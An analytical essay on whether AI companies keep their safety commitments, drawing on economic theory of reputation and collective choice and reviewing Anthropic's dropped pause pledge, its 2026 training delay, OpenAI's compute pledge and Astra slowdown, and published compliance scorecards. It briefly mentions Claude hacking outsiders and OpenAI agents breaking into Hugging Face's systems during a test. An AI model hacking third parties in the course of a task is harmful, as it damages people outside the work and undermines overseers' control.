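### Whose reputation it is

The economist David Kreps explained why an executive who is about to leave might still protect a company's reputation. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) imagines a business run by a series of people, none of whom stays long enough to profit from a reputation for honesty. If each of them buys the business from the last owner and sells it to the next, the price will depend on its reputation, so even an owner who is about to leave will lose money by damaging that reputation. Kreps saw it as part of the purpose of a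 firm to have a reputation that can outlast the people who earned it.

Shares can have the same effect in an AI company. If the share price fully reflected the value of the company's reputation, an executive with a large holding would have a limit closer to 90 than to 26. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so its executives can now see a price every day. But the price also reflects what the company would gain by breaking its commitment, and it can't fall in response to a breach investors haven't heard about, so an executive who sells before the breach becomes public loses nothing.

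Kreps also argued that a firm needs a principle that outsiders can recognise. Nobody can write down in advance what a firm should do in every situation, so people trust it to apply a known rule, and they have to be able to tell afterwards whether it did. "We will pause if the model passes this test" could be such a rule, but almost any decision would fit "We will do what seems responsible". SaferAI's complaint therefore matters in practice, because vague thresholds make breaches harder to see and so lower p.

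A company's reputation also depends on many people who each have only a small stake in it. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Jean Tirole studied groups in which outsiders can see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by what the group has done before. Members then have less incentive to be honest, because they share the credit for good behaviour and the blame for bad with the rest of the group. If older members behaved badly, outsiders won't trust the new ones, who then have little to gain by behaving well, so a bad reputation can last long after the people who caused it have left.

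An Anthropic researcher who explains a commitment carefully in 2027 will have to deal with what colleagues said about the RSP in 2023. She may conclude that there's no point in being careful, because critics will assume she is overselling the commitment anyway. Similarly, if people treat all AI companies as equally untrustworthy, a company gains little by keeping its word, even if they could have checked thoroughly that it did.

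Good reputations can also fade. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson considered a long-lived firm that wants its customers to think it always keeps its word, when it really does so only if that pays. The customers see only noisy evidence of what the firm does. Once they are nearly convinced that it is trustworthy, they blame a bad sign on bad luck, so the firm can get away with cheating now and then. But if it cheats often enough to profit from this, the bad signs accumulate and its customers eventually work out what kind of firm it is.

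The theorem assumes that the firm's character never changes. If outsiders think that new leaders might arrive at any time, they never become completely convinced, and the firm has to keep earning their trust. Turnover among executives can therefore help or hurt. It makes each executive less interested in the long run, but it also keeps outsiders watching. (Scrutiny of Anthropic has certainly not faded. Its critics seem to read every revision of the RSP line by line.)

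### Patient and impatient people deciding together

So far the company has had one discount factor, as if it were one person. This can be a mistake, because a group can be time-inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. A time-inconsistent group plans to do something later and then, with no new information, prefers not to do it. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv considered people who must choose one shared stream of benefits and who discount the future at different rates. They proved that any way of combining the members' preferences will be time-inconsistent, unless it lets one member dictate or sometimes overrides what all of them want.

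Suppose a company has two leaders, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and decides by averaging how much each of them values an option. It can release a model at some date for a benefit of 10, or finish the safety work first and get a benefit of 12.5 one period later. However far off that date is, the patient leader prefers to wait, because 12.5 × 0.9 is 11.25, which is more than 10, while the impatient leader prefers the earlier release, because 12.5 × 0.5 is only 6.25.

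The average does change as the choice gets closer. Five periods ahead, releasing immediately is worth 10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or about 3.11, and waiting is worth 12.5 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶)/2, or about 3.42. So the company plans to wait, and may announce this plan as a commitment. It still narrowly prefers to wait with two periods to go, but prefers to release with one to go. When the date arrives, releasing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 12.5 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 8.75, so the company releases the model.

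This happens because the impatient leader hardly cares about anything five periods away, so he lets the patient one have her way. As the date approaches, he starts to care a great deal. In a real company, the sales director might not oppose a safety policy that won't affect any product for three years, then fight it hard when it threatens this quarter's release. Outsiders who thought of the company as one person would call it weak-willed or dishonest, though neither leader's preferences had changed.

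The result depends on how the company decides. If three leaders took a simple vote between releasing and waiting, the outcome would be the same however far away the date was, because none of them would ever change their vote. With more than two options, though, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Averaging seems closer than voting to how colleagues bargain, since those who care most about a decision usually push hardest. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of others with different discount rates. About three quarters of them became more impatient as the date came closer, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

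Time inconsistency could explain the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, but there are at least two other explanations. Karnofsky says the company learned from flaws in the old policy's design, and changing your mind after learning something isn't time inconsistency. The people running the policy also changed, and Karnofsky was one of the newcomers. Jackson and Yariv show that the company could have abandoned the commitment even if it had learned nothing and nobody had joined or left.

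### Who holds the rope

People who know they will be tempted can remove the choice in advance. The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses, tied to the mast, the standard example of this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Many writers then described constitutions as a people binding itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster expressed serious doubts about comparing constitutions to individual self-binding.

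One of his doubts was that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or later generations. The same may be true of safety policies. A researcher who supported the original RSP may have trusted herself to be careful and wanted to restrain her colleagues, or whoever would be running the company five years later. Outsiders may not mind, since they want the company to be careful no matter who is restrained. But people who never agreed to a restraint are more likely to remove it once they have the power.

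Elster's other doubt was that a society has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments, except perhaps international bodies. Ulysses's crew had wax in their ears and couldn't hear his orders to untie him, but a society can usually undo the limits it sets on itself. A company is better placed, because governments, courts and customers could hold it to its word. Anthropic instead left the power to change the RSP with its own board. Semafor reported that when the company dropped the pause commitment, a board member described the new policy as more flexible than being tied to a mast.

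*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of employees, to check whether it was following its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators can make a breach more likely to come out, though they can't stop Anthropic from changing a commitment. If p rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the most the company should pay to keep its word would rise from 27 to 81. That assumes the evaluators see what matters, and Mowshowitz reports that they have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

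Making a commitment harder to break isn't always better. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the song would cloud his judgement, and that his judgement would recover when it stopped. A company that wants to drop a commitment may be giving in to temptation, or it may have learned that the commitment was a mistake, and a binding commitment would hold it in both cases. Karnofsky objects to pause commitments largely because he doesn't think anyone can say in advance when a pause would be right.

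### If rivals keep going

Most people who defend the end of the pause commitment say a pause by one company would fail because the others would carry on. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, those companies would rather race and have no reason to pause in return. The situation then isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them stop and each continues only because it can't trust the rest. Karnofsky also expects that in the current political climate, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He thinks a call for everyone to stop is more credible from the company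 that is winning, much as a chess player who is ahead can more credibly offer a draw.

His complaint that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risks has little to do with rivals. If finding a model dangerous would force a company to stop for years, its staff will be under pressure not to find that. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With that much uncertainty, staff who dread the consequences of finding a high risk can easily persuade themselves that the risk is low.

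This seems right about the pressure, but it doesn't follow that the consequence should be removed. Courts still sentence people, even though the prospect of a sentence gives defendants a reason to deny their crimes. Another remedy would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model is dangerous.

The argument about rivals depends on how their risks combine. Suppose two companies are each about to build a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one company pauses and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 10%, so the pause removes nearly half the risk. The pause removes almost none of the risk if either model would lead to the same catastrophe, for example because terrorists would use whichever was available. It increases the risk if the remaining company becomes so reckless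 that its own chance of causing a catastrophe rises above 19%.

One company's pause may remove almost none of the risk of misuse. The risk that a company loses control of its own model seems closer to independent, since each company trains and guards its models separately. So "others will do it anyway" is a better excuse for some dangers than for others, and anyone who uses it should say which danger they mean.

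Critics also object to the idea that the world needs a careful company at the front. Whether Anthropic remains careful depends on how it behaves, and if it speeds up whenever a less careful rival does, there will eventually be little difference between them. Others point out that political support for a slowdown depends partly on what AI companies say. Lawmakers who hear from the most safety-minded company that a pause is impossible are unlikely to propose one. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it, because his answer would show whether competition is his real reason for opposing one.

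A company can avoid the problem by making its commitment depend on what others do. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic published a report proposing to pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The blog later dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since one competitor would always refuse. That may prove true, but a company gives up little by making a conditional offer, and the offer becomes valuable if the others make it too.

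For that to happen, the companies would need a way to tell whether everyone had stopped at the same point. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a shared measure of capability based on how well a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Companies could agree not to pass a certain score until their monitoring had improved. On 30 November, OpenAI asked the industry to accept limits on how capable AI may become, but proposed no number, deadline or enforcer.

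The argument about rivals is much stronger against stopping for years than against stopping for weeks. A company with a three-month lead can give up six weeks and still be ahead. Anthropic seemed to have ruled out even a short pause on its own, since the evaluators were the only part of Amodei's September plan it had agreed to carry out alone, but by the end of November it had slowed down unilaterally.

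### Do only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

A more sweeping argument is that it hardly matters what an AI company's leaders want. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can pay for. These funders want a return, so if a company looks willing to shelve a model worth billions for safety's sake, they will fund a rival instead and the careful company will fall behind. Every company that stays at the frontier must therefore act as if it wanted only profit, even if it was founded for another purpose. The favourite example is OpenAI's board crisis, because Microsoft offered to hire the staff.

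If this is right, outsiders can ignore missions, trusts and founders' characters, and ask only whether keeping a commitment is profitable. It would also support the unified-agent view, because a company with many parts that disagree would still behave like a single agent with one simple goal.

Anthropic's prospectus provides some support. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives its revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 25 years of revenue. Revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year, so this doesn't suggest that bankruptcy is near, but the company can't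 afford to stop growing for long.

In other ways, Anthropic has more freedom than the argument implies. It had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Ordinary shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times, so they can't remove its leaders. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay employees in stock, but that pressure is weaker and slower than a hostile vote.

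Another flaw in the argument is that it equates staying in business with making as much money as possible. Competition removes companies that fall too far behind, not those that are slightly less profitable than they could have been, especially if they have a lead and large cash reserves. It is plausible that competition would force out a company that paused for several years, but much less so for one that delayed by several weeks. If AI starts to speed up its own development a great deal, small delays will set a company back further, and it will be less able to absorb them.

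The claim is hard to test on Anthropic because its stated strategy involves doing much of what a profit-seeker would do. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this works best if Anthropic is the leading company. Someone who believes in the strategy would therefore release excellent models and sign huge contracts for computing power, and so would someone who wants only money. An observer can tell them apart only by what they choose when safety and profit conflict.

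### The costly choices Amodei lists

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine criticisms of Anthropic and asked what kind of company it really was. Some were about speed, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate research. Others were about safety and politics, including the loss of the pause commitment, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

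Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints what he wrote. Amodei called the deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, and he defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. He then offered his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that were good for safety and "very costly to us commercially". It included:

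- helping to pass SB 53, when AI regulation was unpopular
- blocking biological questions very aggressively
- delaying the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability
- a dispute with the US Department of War
- supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount. But he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them because of other considerations, some of which the public can't see. He doesn't say which ones.

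Some of these items are stronger evidence than others. SB 53 also applies to Anthropic's rivals, and a company that already follows strict rules may gain when everyone else has to follow them too. Amodei's critics often say this about his proposals. When he called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The stock gift is expensive, but a company could give away 5% of its stock and still release every model as fast as possible. Refusing Chinese customers is better evidence, because Anthropic loses the sales and some of its rivals may pick them up.

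Mythos is the best evidence on the list. Amodei says that Anthropic held it back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A company that cares only about profit should avoid such a sacrifice unless it fears losing even more in a disaster. That fear is reasonable, since hackers using a new model could expose the company that released it to lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, and Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that it did so because it wasn't sure how safe the model was.

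The list is fairly good evidence against the claim that Anthropic always does whatever makes the most money. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a costly commitment, because the company had not promised to hold back Mythos or to give away its stock. Its leaders thought these were good ideas at the time. A commitment matters most when the people in charge no longer think keeping it is a good idea. The clearest case of that on either list is the pause commitment, which Anthropic dropped.

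### The delay and the fourteen-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would be longer if he wasn't satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he argued six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

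Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to prevent the tightest loop, in which each new model is immediately used to develop its successor, and to give researchers time to study the model. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. InfoQ reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 others.

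If the delay is real, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company at the frontier can never slow down alone. The sceptics doubt that outsiders can tell whether it is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough. But Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, as a risk to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that something probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. That is a good reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic also first disclosed the delay where it was more likely to put investors off, which is a reason to doubt that it slowed down to win praise.

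The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay didn't interrupt the products it was selling. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic lost less than six weeks because its other work continued.

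An act is a costly signal if an insincere company would find it too expensive to imitate. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced its delay shows little about what investors thought of the delay, because a large index was adding the stock that day, which forced many funds to buy it. Some people still cite the rise as evidence that the delay was not a costly signal. A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI, which many critics consider less careful, had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If both companies can withstand a delay, a delay does little to distinguish them. The two delays do suggest that competition leaves both companies more room to slow down than their executives sometimes claim.

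Some critics think the real purpose was to promote regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, noted that the draft bill Anthropic had circulated defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. That definition would cover many companies far behind the frontier. This is a fair criticism of the bill, and it fits the view that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay its own model, since it could have trained the model on time and lobbied for the same law.

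The 14-day wait is a weaker test of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, because it probably requires only a small one and a breach would be hard to detect. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is more honest than calling them promises, but it also means Anthropic could end them without breaking its word.

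Amodei made a much larger statement in the same essay, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice if that were true, or why he would then stop. The statement has no test or threshold and depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The January deadline is more modest but easier to learn from. If the safety work isn't finished by then and a rival has just released a better model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to wait longer.

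## How far companies have done what they said

Nobody knows yet what Anthropic will do in January, but researchers have been able to check many of the commitments AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. The companies' record of keeping them is mixed. Researchers checked the White House commitments item by item and found that the average company could show it had done about half of what it said.

### The White House commitments, item by item

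Wang and colleagues checked the eight White House commitments using 30 indicators, with wording taken directly from the text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company got one point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

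Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since companies passed about half the indicators, two people guessing at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The agreement is therefore decent but not especially strong, so small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

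OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4. Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar ways to label AI-generated media, but many got those points automatically because they don't make models that produce images or sound. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. The average was only 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

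The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments, and they got the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores.

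If the commitments mostly described what the leading companies were already doing, a high score is weak evidence that the promises changed anything. A company that was already attacking its own models to find flaws in June 2023 would have earned the point for red-teaming without doing anything new. Nobody has measured what these companies would have done without signing.

### Whether silence counts as failure

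Only one of the eight commitments was to publish something, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. A company could have privately done everything the other 23 indicators describe and still have scored zero on them.

If a company would have announced keeping a promise, its silence suggests that it did not keep it. A reward for reporting flaws is almost useless if nobody knows about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably offered no such reward for their AI systems. Silence about model weights is much weaker evidence, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and may have had little to protect. The 17% average therefore probably understates how many companies protect their weights, though it accurately reflects how few have shown that they do.

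Treating silence as failure makes little difference to the top companies' scores. OpenAI missed five points, two of them for information it had committed to publishing. If it was doing the other three things without disclosing them, its score would rise from 83% to 93%. A company near the bottom could have a much wider gap between what it did and what it disclosed.

Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse material. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium. So the average of 53% could be too high or too low.

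AI Lab Watch argues that a company should show that it is doing what it announced. This is reasonable, since a commitment meant to reassure the public can't do so if the public can't check it. But a company may have kept a commitment without proving that it did.

### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework. The frameworks were due by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Four companies had joined the original 16, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 still had not published one by November, including all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published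 framework in June 2026.

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the pledge, and a framework can contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, for a version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 would have scored 54%.

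These percentages are easy to misread as rates of promise-keeping. Cohere could have carried out every word of its framework and still scored 8%. Firm wording also earned more points than phrases like "may consider", so a company that promised a lot and did nothing could outscore one that promised little and did it all. (The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third.)

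The scores measure how far a company has made commitments that outsiders can hold it to. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to avoid "severe" risks without saying what counts as severe, outsiders will find it very hard to show that it broke the promise.

Some companies also revised their frameworks in ways that make it harder for outsiders to hold them to their commitments. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable, in response to new tests. In the next version, it wrote that it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary. It also replaced the names of its internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.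 Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its 2026 revision at length.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they write. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in areas such as risk assessment and governance, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0.

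| Company | White House indicators met, from Wang and colleagues | Framework score, from Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F (0.33) |

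The institute sent all nine companies a survey, and five answered. It admits that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, that it has to assume their official reports are true, and that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. Its own views also affect the grades a little, because it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed that call.

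The experts complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the worry that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. These four companies also got the four highest grades, which is less surprising given that a company like DeepSeek never pledged to pause and so had no pledge to weaken.

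Averages like these can't show why a company did or didn't do what it said. A company that didn't may have had a higher priority, its departments may have failed to coordinate, or the people who cared about the commitment may have left. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at individual cases.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's superalignment team never came close to receiving the 20% of computing power that the company pledged in July 2023, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. By then Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had resigned, and OpenAI had folded the team's work into other research (Goldman, 2024).

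OpenAI could argue that it hadn't yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team, because it had promised the computing power over four years and fewer than one had passed. The company could have planned to provide most of the computing power later. But the pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become easier to keep as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 5% after two. The team reportedly went short in the first year, when keeping the pledge would have taken the largest share of computing power from other projects.

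The change of personnel explains only part of this. The team was short of computing power while Sutskever and Leike were still running it, so their departure can't have caused the shortage. The shortage more likely contributed to their departure, since Leike complained about computing power when he left and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) later reported. Sutskever's loss of influence after the board crisis in November 2023 may have made the shortage worse, but if the team never came close to its promised share, the problem probably began before then.

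A failure of coordination between departments doesn't explain this well either. The team's requests seem to have reached the people who could grant them, and those people said no. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders wanted the chips for other work more than they wanted to keep the pledge. Someone who treated OpenAI as a single agent that cared most about building better models would have predicted this.

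But that person would have had trouble explaining why OpenAI made such an expensive pledge. If Sutskever pushed for it, as the commenter on AI Lab Watch's announcement had heard, the pledge makes sense as a concession to a powerful colleague. So the individualist view seems to explain the pledge better, though the unified-agent view explains well enough why OpenAI didn't deliver.

### Safety reports that came late

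In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities, limits and safety. It described the March release as experimental, but that label doesn't make a model that anyone can use less dangerous.

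xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results. xAI's draft framework, from February, also contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds had gone. xAI may have decided that they were in the wrong place, or it may have removed a limit because it had already crossed it. It offered no clear justification for weakening the document.

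Missing model cards are puzzling on the theory that a company breaks its word only when keeping it is expensive. If the tests are finished, writing them up costs very little compared with training the model, and a company that wanted to look responsible should publish on time. (If the tests aren't finished, a delayed model card may be hiding a more serious breach.)

At Google, a failure between departments is plausible. Product managers may have worked towards a launch date while safety researchers were still completing their report, without anyone delaying the launch. Google did publish the model card within weeks, which suggests that somebody there still meant to keep the promise. But Google also defended releasing the model without one, so this can't have been purely an oversight. If it happened with several models in a row, this explanation would be less convincing, because Google's leaders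 could require a model card before every release.

xAI may have had hardly any safety department that could fail. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team, or any procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Because Musk has so much power over the company, that absence is evidence of what he thinks is important. Explaining xAI's conduct by a failed routine is then much the same as explaining it by the company's aims. There is no good public evidence that a change of personnel caused either delay.

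### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the clearest recent case of a company accepting a setback that its own safety framework called for. OpenAI confirmed the slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and *Time* covered it the same day in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI slowed down for two reasons, only one of which came from its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Then, on 7 August, it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Roughly, a model at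 that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, said that its safeguards were now good enough, and announced that it would release the model soon.

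The delay came at a bad time for the business. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and that investors were disappointed by how far its revenue growth lagged behind Anthropic's. OpenAI also estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

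Sceptics whom 刘 quotes suggest that a company could use a safety pause as an excuse for a training run that has gone badly, because outsiders can't tell the difference. This doesn't fit Astra very well, since the model got a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, and OpenAI had told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such an excuse is harder to rule out for the larger run, because OpenAI hasn't published that run's results.

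A more serious doubt is whether the framework made much difference. After a public break-in, and with a stock market listing ahead, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to avoid a second incident even without a framework. It also judged for itself whether Astra was dangerous and whether the safeguards were adequate. It formally called the model Critical only in the announcement that declared it safe enough to release, so it never had to say publicly that a model was too dangerous and then wait for a solution.

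Still, OpenAI had easier options. The Future of Life Institute's experts had criticised it for leaving room in the framework to relax its requirements in response to competitors, and for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers. There is no sign that OpenAI did either. It also admitted that its own model might be at the highest danger level, although this was inconvenient. Karnofsky worried that, under the old RSP, this kind of pressure would distort a company's judgement. Evidently it doesn't always, at least when the expected delay is weeks rather than years.

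Personnel changes didn't stop the slowdown. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI dissolved the central team that ran its preparedness work. OpenAI denied this and said that the specialists in each area now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Whichever account is right, the framework affected what the company did. The computing pledge had fared much worse. One likely reason is that the framework specified a level of danger and what the company had to do when it was reached, whereas the pledge had no public schedule and depended on people who wanted the same chips for other work.

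The weeks before the pause do suggest a failure inside the organisation. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test in which a model could use tools, and in June employees had advised that a suspicious test didn't need to stop. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A routine thus replaces an employee's judgement about whether to interrupt colleagues, which should help if the organisational-process model explains the failure.

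### What a company's score predicts

A very high score in the White House study was a good sign that a company would publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. The study's evidence ended in December 2024, two months before the frameworks were due. Of the ten companies it scored that also signed the Seoul pledge, the six with the highest scores all published a framework. Among the other four, Nvidia (50%) and Cohere (43%) published one, while IBM (53%) and Inflection (37%) did not. The scores were therefore little help in predicting which of these four would publish. The largest companies also have more staff to write such documents, so publication may partly reflect size.

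The scores are a poor guide to what a company will do when a commitment becomes hard to keep. In the White House study, OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although the evidence covers the year it disbanded its superalignment team. The point was fair under the rules because OpenAI was still publishing safety research. But it counted the same as the point for reporting what its models can do. Every company earned the reporting point, and such reports also serve as advertising.

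For predicting whether a promise will be kept, knowing what kind of promise it is helps at least as much as knowing which company made it. The companies' average scores ranged from 13% to 83%, and the averages for the eight commitments ranged from 17% to 92%. Some of the spread across commitments comes from the small number of indicators for each one and from the automatic points for watermarking. Even so, a prediction of whether Meta will protect its model weights should draw on the industry's record on security as well as Meta's overall score.

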